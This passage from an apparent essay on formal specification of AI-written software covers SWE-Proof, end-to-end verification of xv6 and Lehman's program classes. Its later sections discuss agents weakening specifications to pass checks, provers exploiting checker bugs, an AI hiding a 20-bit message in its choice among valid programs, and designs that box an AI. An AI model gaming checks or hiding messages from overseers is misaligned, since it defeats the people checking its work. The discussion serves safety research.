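### Real bug reports

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) adds formal specifications to 500 problems users reported in Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too wide would pass.

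Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the problems without help and 95% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

The extra ten percentage points measure how valuable a good specification is, not how easily people could provide one. Ma and colleagues' system built the correct specifications with access to the human programmers' fix and the tests, neither of which is available to someone with a new bug report.

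### If people write the specifications

The closed-domain argument faces a difficulty whether an AI or people write the specification. An AI needs a world model to write it, which opens the domain again. If people write it, the AI's useful work can't go beyond what they can state and check.

An AI restricted to specifications written by people could still do things that no person can. For example, experts could check that a formal specification states the Riemann hypothesis correctly without being able to prove it, and an AI could then look for the proof.

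Many people who want software can't state precisely what they want. The owner of the booking site can't specify "better", and an AI that only meets specifications will never mention that the price ranking ignores cleaning fees. Even specialists make mistakes, as half of CLEVER's references suggest. Making the AI better at proving doesn't help with either problem.

### If AI writes the specifications

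How much an AI must know about the world depends on what it specifies. For Hyperkernel, most of the missing knowledge was about notation and hardware, and 519 lines were enough to convey it. Lahiri describes another favourable case, 3DGen, in which AI agents turned written internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network formats. A verified tool then generated the programs that read data in those formats. The committees that wrote the standards had already decided what the formats should be.

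Specifying MongoDB, a database that Specula examined, required knowing what its developers had decided. In standard Raft, the system reports an entry as committed only when most of the computers have it in permanent storage. MongoDB can be set to report this as soon as most of them have it in memory, which is faster but may lose data in a crash. An AI that applied the standard rule would have reported this deliberate choice as a bug, but Specula found the choice in the project's revision history.

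The developers had already decided whether customers would accept the risk, and reading that history takes less knowledge than making the decision. For a new product, no such record exists, so an AI that had to decide would need a full world model to predict how customers use the database and how much losing data would harm them.

An AI that writes both the specification and the program could also make its own task easier by weakening the specification. Cheng and colleagues warn that agents may weaken a rule or adjust a description just to pass a check. Specula therefore uses two opposing checks: the description must allow all the observed behavior of the real system, but no states that break the rules. This makes cheating harder, but if the agents have inferred the wrong rule, the second check enforces it.

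### AI drafts and people check

As a middle course, AI can draft a specification that people review and keep, while the code can change. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) tries this on a small online-banking program. Nobody read the code line by line. A conservation rule and its proof stayed the same when the program was extended from one-time operations to scheduled ones as well, and the AI added correct lower-level rules that the author hadn't thought of. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar division of labour, in which a person supplied the main ideas and the AI supplied the detailed consistency checks.

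The banking study also found that once specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections. A reviewer who reads only the new version could easily miss the omission. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 changes to a specification and found that five introduced false statements.

Human review is far from perfect. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The AI-written specifications may have been good, but experts had also given a high rating to the specification that accepts an empty list. Cheng and colleagues consider human review expensive and unreliable.

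Small error rates add up in a large system. Suppose a program needs 50 separate specifications, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, as in the sample from Wang and colleagues. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which still leaves the owner with about a two-in-five chance of at least one mistake.

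### Asking the user

People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several programs from a request and looks for an input for which their outputs differ. It might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user answers no, it discards every program that gives this output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

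Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining readings, so ten answers could separate up to 1,024. But this works only if the right reading is among the candidates. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all reasonable readings, up to four per task, of tasks on which its earlier specification hadn't matched the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of these tasks, and one of Claude's new readings provably matched it in only nine of them.

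Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Tests, altered outputs and AI judges can show that a specification contradicts itself or fits the examples badly, but when two readings fit equally well, the user has to choose. Ma and colleagues also accept that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches an informal request. An AI that knew the user very well could often predict the choice and ask fewer questions, but some users won't know the answer until they have tried the program.

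## How much specification work can be separated from the world?

A user can choose between two readings of a request, but the specification of a large system also contains many choices that users never see, such as how one part of a kernel passes memory to another. These internal specifications matter to the dispute over whether formal methods merely move the difficulty from programs into specifications. If a machine can catch the mistakes in them, much of the work that moves into specifications requires no knowledge of the program's users.

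### Inner specifications

Suppose a program has to determine whether a number x occurs in a list. It sorts the list and then uses binary search, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain x, and repeats. The outer specification O requires the answer yes exactly when x is in the original list. An inner specification T describes what the search may expect from the sorter. Engineers then prove two statements:

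1. The sorter satisfies T.
2. With any sorter that satisfies T, the whole program satisfies O.

It follows that the program satisfies O, and T doesn't appear in that conclusion. A badly chosen T either blocks one of the proofs or does no harm:

- **Too weak.** Let T be S₁, which requires only ascending order. A sorter that always returns the empty list satisfies S₁, but the program would then answer no to every question. The second proof fails.
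- **Too strong.** Let T require a permutation in which each entry is larger than the one before. No sorter can do this for 2, 1, 2, so the first proof fails.
- **Odd but harmless.** Let T require ascending order and the same numbers, but allow the sorter to drop repeats. Both proofs succeed, because one copy of x is enough to find it. If the owner later wants to know how often x occurs, the second proof will fail and expose the weakness.

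End-to-end verification means proving a whole system against one outer specification. Erbsen recommends it in the 2023 doctoral thesis *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* because it is extremely hard to state the right notion of correctness for a single component in isolation.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, applied the method to a controller that switches a light in response to network commands. They represented the application, device drivers, compiler and a RISC-V processor as one mathematical object in Coq and proved that it works correctly. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions.

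In this system, the description of the processor's instructions is an inner specification. For CompCert it was an outer one, so the proof did not detect mistakes such as the missing size limit on a PowerPC instruction. If the CompCert team had also tried to prove that a processor design matched the description, that proof would have failed.

The network card and the light are outside the proof, so the outer specification has to describe which packets count as commands and which signals the processor should send in reply. The guarantee also assumes that the manufactured chip matches its design. Somebody has to decide who may switch the light, and engineers can't learn from a failed proof that strangers should be locked out, because a light that anyone can switch may satisfy its specification. A later system, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen,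 Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), changes a stored bit only when it receives an authenticated message. Its outer specification consists of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic-curve cryptography, and mentions no other programming language.

### A theorem about a console

The light controller is a very small system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a teaching kernel that has a file system, runs on several processor cores and provides the usual Unix system calls. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days.

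The main theorem covers only console input and output, and when the power goes on and off. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only permitted response is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove this, the researchers had to show that the kernel starts the right programs, keeps their memory separate, handles interrupts and recovers its files after a power cut, although the theorem states none of these internal requirements.

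Both effects of a faulty inner specification occurred. The researchers first assumed that a processor core is always awake while it runs a user's program. The proof exposed a RISC-V instruction that lets such a program put the core to sleep, so they had to correct the assumption. In contrast, their specification of the function that prints kernel messages requires it to print some text but leaves the wording open, because the wording didn't matter for the theorem.

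The outer theorem also has gaps. A computer that never printed anything would satisfy it, so the researchers also ran the system to check that it responds. The theorem doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's secret data. It guarantees nothing about the console if the user overwrites the shell, the program that reads typed commands. It also assumes that the disk writes each sector, a small block of data, either completely or not at all.

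End-to-end verification removes the need to trust the inner specifications, but somebody still has to write them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing theirs, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. This work has moved from the code into the specifications, but it is still largely closed. Once O and the model of the computer are fixed, a proof checker can determine whether a proposed T is good enough, so an AI can try one T after another without asking anybody, as it does with programs and proofs.

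### Reuse

The outer specification still contains facts about machines, which many programs can share. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a formal description of RISC-V instructions that RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, had already adopted. They found one bug in it, and the correction can benefit everyone who uses the description. An undiscovered bug can affect every proof that relies on the faulty part. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to write their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

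Let g be the work of establishing the facts that n programs share, and u the work of establishing what is particular to each program. Without reuse, the total is n(g + u). With reuse, it is

g + nu.

If g is ten person-years and u is one, a hundred programs require 110 person-years instead of 1,100. If u is also ten, they require 1,010 instead of 2,000, and the saving stays below half however many programs there are. Reuse therefore helps more with programs like compilers, where u is small, than with programs like the booking site, where u is large.

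### Size

A specification can be much shorter than a program that is long because someone has made it fast. Even one subtraction in xv6 shows how this happens. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry takes 360 bytes. To find an entry's position k in the table, it takes the distance from the start, 360k bytes, and has to divide by 360. The compiler GCC avoids a division instruction. It first shifts the bits three places to the right, which divides by 8 and leaves 45k. It then multiplies by a number M chosen so that

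45 × M ≡ 1 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The processor keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the product, which equal k. On a toy machine that keeps eight bits, M would be 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. For the entry at position 2, the machine would calculate 90 × 165 = 14,850 = 58 × 256 + 2 and keep the 2.

The specification of this code is "return the entry's position", and it stays the same if a compiler finds a better trick. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala study a larger case in *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction*. Some processors lack certain instructions, so a routine has to perform them in software without disturbing the program that was running. The routine is tricky to write, but its goal can be stated in one sentence: programs should behave as they would on a processor that has the instruction.

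The difficulty then reappears in the proof. The standard for the cryptographic function SHA-384 uses a helper function called Sigma0, which optimised code takes apart and rearranges. Boston and Breese's *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that automatic tools struggle with such changes, and that each optimisation needs at least one theorem to justify it. Proving these theorems is a mathematical problem, which is a kind of problem AI is now good at.

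Payroll software is long because it contains tax bands, exemptions and exceptions to the exemptions, and a complete specification has to contain them too. Haskell for all lists the belief that specifications are simpler than code as a common misconception. That objection applies strongly to payroll but much less to SHA-384.

### Encapsulation

Even a payroll system has parts that never deal with people directly. Suppose that h is the number of hours an employee worked in a week, r is the hourly rate, and overtime after 40 hours earns half as much again. The pay is

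r × (h + ½ × max(0, h − 40)).

At 20 euros an hour, the pay for 46 hours is 20 × 49 = 980 euros. A programmer needs no further facts to write this function. Whoever supplies h has to decide whether travelling to a customer counts as work.

The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha gives the example of software for a machine that treats cancer with neutron beams. Nobody knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but engineers can prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, which is part of the designers' plan for treating patients. Similarly, no one can formalise "attractive" for a web page, but a designer who has decided on a footer with three columns of links can specify that footer.

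In 1980, Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, made the stronger claim that any system can be divided until a specification fully defines every module, according to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post that quotes his paper of the same name. If he is right, an AI that only meets specifications could write all the code for any system, including a social app.

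Dividing the work may be most of the difficulty, though. Panchekha points out that one can always split a task into "do the thing, then do nothing", and that it is hard to tell whether writing a smaller specification is progress or only hides the problem elsewhere. Useful divisions can also go out of date. According to *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001), larger systems are built from fully specified modules, but the modules' specifications inevitably have to change as the system's surroundings do. If a new law starts overtime at 38 hours, the pay function is wrong even though its old proof is still valid.

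### When nobody agrees on the specification

In the Galois essay *Specifications Don't Exist*, the verification researcher Mike Dodds expects the four answers to work for only a small part of software. He lists five marks of a useful formal specification: it is mathematically clean, it is easy to reason about, it has a clear boundary, designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels fit this description naturally, and they are also the famous successes of formal verification. Dodds suspects that once a system has a good specification, verifying it is expensive rather than difficult.

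A web browser has no such specification. The PDF format is hard to specify too, even though an association maintains a standard for it and many independent programs read it. Users who can't open a document tend to blame the program, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty documents, and each does so differently. Galois couldn't classify most of the files in a large collection of PDFs as clearly good or clearly bad. After several years of work with the association, the company had a formal specification that neither matched existing readers nor defined what they should do.

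PDF is an awkward case for encapsulation. Dodds lists parsers among the suitable programs, but what a PDF reader should accept depends on what other companies' programs produce and how much annoyance people will tolerate. A committee had decided the network formats that AI agents formalised in 3DGen, and programs could reject anything else. PDF has a committee too, but a reader that followed its standard strictly would lose users.

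Dodds also reports that clients often haven't thought about the situation when asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour. If they are told that the system departs from its documents, they may reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago. Dodds predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. More systems could still become suitable for verification, since today's are suitable partly because researchers spent half a century developing ways to specify them.

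### Specification by conversation

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is less troubled by missing specifications. His December 2025 essay *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* argues that people have always specified almost all programs in ordinary language and cleared up ambiguities by talking. For example, a customer asks for a daily average, and the programmer asks whether the customer wants the mean or the median. For orders of 10, 10 and 100 euros, the mean is 40 and the median is 10. Language models let computers take part in these conversations.

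On this view, people build up a specification by responding to what they see, so needing several rounds is not a failure. Brooker still expects programmers to turn to exact languages such as SQL and TLA⁺ where precise answers matter, especially where a wrong answer might go unnoticed. Once everybody has agreed in these conversations on what "average" or "authenticated" means, later requests can reuse that meaning.

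Brooker's account allows the AI's programming to be closed within each round, although the project as a whole is open. The customer and the programmer agree on a provisional S, the AI finds a program that satisfies it, and the customer tries the program and changes S. Faster proving shortens only the AI's part. If customers need a week with each version before they know what to change, ten rounds take at least ten weeks.

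A specification that changes every week also has little time to repay the effort of writing it.

### Lehman's classes

Lehman's 1980 paper sorted programs by how they relate to the world:

- **S-programs.** A specification completely defines what the program must do. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) gives the example of finding the lowest common multiple of two numbers.
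- **P-programs.** The program solves a real-world problem approximately, and people judge it by how well the solution works in practice.
- **E-programs.** The program carries out part of a human activity and becomes part of the world it describes, so using it changes what people need from it.

One of Lehman's examples of a P-program was a chess program. The rules define the best move exactly, but no computer can search the whole game, so the program has to approximate. Chess is still a closed domain, because the program's approximations can be tested by playing games, which the rules score. A weather forecast is also an approximation, but it can be tested only against the actual weather. Lehman and Ramil later dropped the P class because, for many purposes, its members fit into one of the other two.

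Requirements change most in E-programs. Suppose a social app shows the posts with the most comments first, because its owner takes comments as a sign of interest. Some users notice and start writing posts that provoke quarrels. Comments are then no longer a reliable sign of interest, although the code still meets its specification. The owner couldn't have avoided this by studying users more carefully before the launch, because they didn't yet behave that way. Lehman wrote that a program of this kind may be "formally correct but useless", or violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

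The table classifies five programs. Lehman and Ramil classify compilers as S-programs, and Expressions of Change lists operating systems and business administration software among its examples of E-programs. The other classifications follow from the definitions.

| Program | Class | What a lasting specification can cover | What may force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | S | the output for every key and message | a timing leak, or an attack on the cipher itself |
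| Compiler | S | agreement between source and compiled program | a new version of the language or a new processor |
| Kernel | near S if small, E as part of a full operating system | the effect of each system call | new devices, or new ideas about what attackers can observe |
| Payroll system | E, with many S modules | the calculation for given hours and rules | new laws, or disputes about what counts as work |
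| Social app | E | storing posts and delivering messages | users' reactions to the app |

Payroll and the social app belong to the same class, but payroll is much easier to specify. Legislators publish tax rules before they take effect, and an employer's software rarely causes them to change. The app's owner has to discover the new requirement from behaviour the app helped produce.

There is little evidence on how much software belongs in each class. Lehman and Ramil write that most systems on which businesses and other organisations depend are E-programs, but they give no count. Dodds, drawing on years of work with clients, calls naturally specifiable systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche, but those clients may not be typical. Lehman's claim that E-programs must keep changing or become less useful began with studies of a single IBM operating system. Data from several companies later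 supported it, but *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) found continuing disagreement about Lehman's laws as a whole. Most of the apparent exceptions were in open-source software.

The share of S-programs also depends on what one counts. Most distinct programs may be E-programs, but nearly all of them rely on a few ciphers, compilers and kernels, where a fault can affect millions of computers. Counting modules instead of programs would raise the share of S-programs further, since even a social app has to sort lists and encrypt messages. The share would be lower for a company deciding what to build next, because it can usually download the cipher and the compiler, leaving its own programmers mostly the work that depends on its customers.

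## Would an AI that only met specifications lack a model of the world?

A company could give an AI only jobs that come with a good specification, such as writing ciphers, compilers and the calculations inside a payroll system. Supporters of the closed-domain argument expect such an AI to need no more knowledge of the world than a chess engine. People often run three claims together here:

- The task claim: doing these jobs well requires no facts about the world beyond those in the specification.
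- The knowledge claim: the AI has no such facts, and so no world model.
- The motive claim: the AI has no reason to use such facts, even if it has them.

A closed task directly supports only the task claim. The checker gives the same result for the same program and proof, whether they come from an AI that has read every newspaper ever printed or one that has read only Lean code. The knowledge claim depends on the AI's training. The motive claim depends on what that training rewarded and on what the AI's output can change.

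### How provers learn

Theorem provers are a good test of the knowledge claim because some are trained on far more text than others. The language model in the first version of AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry, was trained from scratch in a formal language made for geometry. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that the system might need another equally intensive round of training to prove anything outside geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that, for the second version, a model trained from scratch did about as well on 50 olympiad problems as one first trained on mathematical texts.

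Mathematics as a whole is much broader. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover trained first on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text on mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Lean's main library, and then by attempting about 97,000 problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained in similar stages on a far larger scale. The table compares their results on MiniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate problems, with those of two provers built on large language models.

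| Prover | What its model read first | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens on mathematics and code | 50.8% |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | 96.3% with two chip-minutes per problem, 99.6% with 500 chip-days |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | the training text of a large language model | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | the training text of a large language model | 99.6% |

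NanoProof was trained with very little computing, so its low score doesn't show that a prover needs general knowledge. Training just the language model underlying one rival prover took about a thousand times as much computing as all of NanoProof's training. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small search systems could keep up with large language models given the same amount of computing.

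AlphaProof is more informative because its own network was trained only on code and mathematics, yet its best score equals Seed-Prover's. The tests used different versions of the problems and different amounts of computing, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a prover can apparently become excellent at competition mathematics without training on novels or the news.

However, AlphaProof had help from models with broader training. A prover needs many different theorems to practice on, whereas a chess program can start every practice game from the same position. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, several problems required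 contestants to find an answer before proving it. Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

Hubert and colleagues call the early reading "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller stock of formal proofs. One reason is that a checker gives no credit for a near miss. If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

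1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 27.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.01%, that falls to 0.3%. A model that always fails gets the same score every time and has nothing to learn from. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore starts from a large language model that can already prove some theorems, and rewards it whenever Lean accepts a proof.

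Recent provers rely even more on ordinary language. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes one model that uses proofs in ordinary language to sketch a series of lemmas in Lean, and another that learns by trial and error to prove theorems in Lean using various tools. Alpöge worked with Claude, a general-purpose model, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. The knowledge claim is therefore false of the strongest provers in use today, which do know about people, although nobody has shown that they need this knowledge.

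### When would knowledge of the world pay?

Suppose training rewards an AI only when the checker accepts a proof. The best argument that the AI would have no motive to learn about the world is that knowing facts about it, such as what hotel guests like, can't make an invalid proof valid. But such facts can still be useful in other ways.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. An AI that knows how examiners choose problems can guess which method will work, as a student does, and this may shorten its search. Such guessing is mostly harmless, but it rewards the AI for modeling people.

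Faults in the checking software are a more serious case. Kripner and Straka found that the program connecting their prover to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They corrected the fault and checked every final proof separately. An AI could exploit such a fault without knowing anything about people, so lacking a model of the world would do little to prevent it. But an AI that understood the computers around it could look for faults in many more places.

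A company that keeps the AIs whose programs it likes and retrains the others also selects for whatever pleases it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training itself, because it acts less often.

Finally, an AI could acquire a goal that extends beyond the next proof. In a 2021 conversation with Scott Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued that an extremely capable science AI with goals of its own might want more resources. It would then have a reason to learn about the outside world, including its people, and might learn quickly. Shah was much less worried about systems only somewhat more capable than humans. A closed task does not rule out such a goal, although it gives the AI no obvious reason to develop one.

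### An AI that only outputs proofs

One response is to let the AI have any knowledge of the world but restrict its output. Yudkowsky explored this idea in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside several layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits could steer people if the question is which policy to follow.

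Alice's last design is an AI that outputs proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier turns each proof into a single 0 or 1, and people then destroy the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work. The design relies on neither the knowledge claim nor the motive claim, because even an AI that understands its keepers in detail can only supply a valid proof or fail to.

Bob objects that the box is now useless for making advanced AI safe, because the hard work in that field is thinking up the theorems. Bob estimates that the researchers would be a week or a month ahead if they had had such a box from the beginning. If the AI also suggests the theorems, it gains a rich channel for influencing people. The same dilemma arises over who writes a specification. But Bob grants that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead. The box's value depends on how many good questions are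 waiting to be answered, and there are many about compilers and ciphers.

For software, a single bit isn't enough, because the owner needs the program itself. If N programs would pass the check, the AI's choice among them can carry up to

log₂ N bits.

Suppose a sorting program has 20 places where either of two instructions would work. The AI could then hide a 20-bit message in its choice among the 2²⁰ versions without changing any output. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI could only deliver it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This requirement is demanding for programs. An owner could ask for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, and the alphabetically first if there are several, but the AI would have to prove that every shorter program fails. The post also suggests a weaker rule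 that limits how much information the choice can contain.

### Avoiding models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to put more effort into AI that doesn't model people, alongside AI that does. One reason is that people could better trust their audits of its work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it has learned what they approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone.

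Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Let one design in ten be good, and let every good design look good. If 5% of the bad designs also look good, then a design that passes inspection is good with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

If the AI can make half of the bad designs look good, the probability falls to about 18%. A proof checker is more reliable here because psychological manipulation can't change its result. But it checks only the program, so people still have to judge the specification.

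Their other main reason is that mistakes in building an AI would be less dangerous if it knew little about people. If a programming error makes an AI pursue the wrong goal, it is better for that goal to concern puzzles than human feelings. An AI that doesn't understand people is also worse at deceiving them.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that somebody has to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't involve people, and that it's hard to see how to automate that step without modelling people. They add that modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs.

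Shah developed this objection in a comment on the article. Picking one behaviour out of 2ᵏ possibilities takes k bits of information, and the most useful AI systems will have the most bits about what people want, which amounts to understanding people well. Shah allowed that tools working to formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited.

An AI without a model of the world would be limited in how well its programs could serve their users, but the limit varies because the specification can supply information the AI lacks. Suppose a booking site involves 40 yes-or-no design choices and the owner's specification settles 30 of them. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and an AI that knows nothing about guests can't tell which of these they would prefer. A good specification of a cipher, by contrast, settles nearly everything its users care about, so the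 AI needs little more information about them.

By 2021 Garrabrant was stressing a different advantage. People may be able to look inside an AI and see whether it is thinking about humans at all, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI that does think about humans is doing so honestly or planning to manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second is harder but was more hopeful about supervising AIs that think about humans. He also expected that learning to reason from humans would usually be far easier than discovering reasoning from scratch. The provers support this expectation so far, since both AlphaProof and NanoProof began with text and proofs that people had written.

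### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses a similar plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a model, to make sure it considers nothing outside those problems.

Hubinger doubts that this restriction is enough, because a model that reasons only about its own problems could still create other models that reason about more than that. Verified programming has the same weakness. A specification might require a program that takes any table of past records and finds the forecasting rule with the smallest error, as measured by a stated formula. An AI with no knowledge of hotels could write this program. Once a hotel owner runs it on a few years of bookings, the program will build a model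 of the guests.

The other large uncertainty is how useful the plan would be. Confining an AI to technical problems could severely limit what people can do with it, though Hubinger thinks that solving some of those problems, such as how proteins fold, could bring enormous benefits. Such an AI couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that speeds up the development of broader systems. For example, an AI that only optimised numerical code to a fixed specification could make large language models cheaper to train by producing faster code for graphics processors.

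### Competition and the for-loop

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises two objections to building verified tools instead of generally capable AI. The first is that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People should use explicit software where it performs better, but they will still use machine learning for other tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of that.

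This is a strong objection to relying on verified tools alone. Nobody has a formal specification of what a tumour looks like on a scan, so a hospital will use a neural network. The owner of a booking site won't spend months on a specification if a rival can tell a general AI to improve its site and see results the same day. The objection is much weaker for compilers and ciphers, where the specification exists and a mistake can affect millions of users.

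The second objection is that a tool easily becomes an agent. Someone will ask it which action would be best and have it express the answer as commands for a robot. Then a "trivial for-loop" that carries out the commands and asks again is enough to turn the tool into an agent.

A general language model needs a world model to choose the best action for a robot, because that depends on how the robot's surroundings will respond. But when an AI only has to meet a specification, the user can put the world model in the specification. Suppose a warehouse owner includes a simulator of the building and asks for the commands that move the most parcels in the simulation. The simulator's rules define the moves, the states and the score, so the task is closed. The owner then runs the commands in the real warehouse, measures the results, updates the simulator and asks again.

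Each question in this loop is as closed as a chess problem, but the whole system acts in the world. If the simulator leaves out the people who work in the aisles, the commands that work best in simulation may send the robot into one of them. A narrow AI therefore stays harmless only while nobody connects it to a model of the world and a way to act in that world.

### Narrow tools beside general AI

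Despite these objections, Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software as one safeguard among several. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, while a proof can remove whole classes of bugs for good. It adds that verified software could protect power grids, water supplies and transport, which would limit the damage that criminals or a rogue AI could do. Each application may be narrow, but a method that produces many could cover a great deal. The post concedes that the approach suits areas people understand well, such as managing an electrical grid, and doesn't suit chatbots.

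Better software security can help make AI safe, because safety depends partly on whether attackers can steal the AI, although some critics answer that such security would be welcome but isn't a plan for AI safety. A developer's great care over how its most capable model behaves is of little help if a hostile government copies the model and uses it for something else.

This case for verified software doesn't depend on the knowledge claim or the motive claim. If a sound checker accepts a proof that Beh(p) ⊆ S, the result holds whether p came from a random search or from an AI that understands people better than they understand themselves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a framework, by Dalrymple and colleagues, that is meant for that kind of AI. The framework puts a verifier between the AI and the world because the AI may be able to exploit human psychology.

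The guarantee covers only what passes through the verifier. If the AI can also send emails, open network connections or chat with the engineers who write its specifications, its owner has to control those routes by other means.
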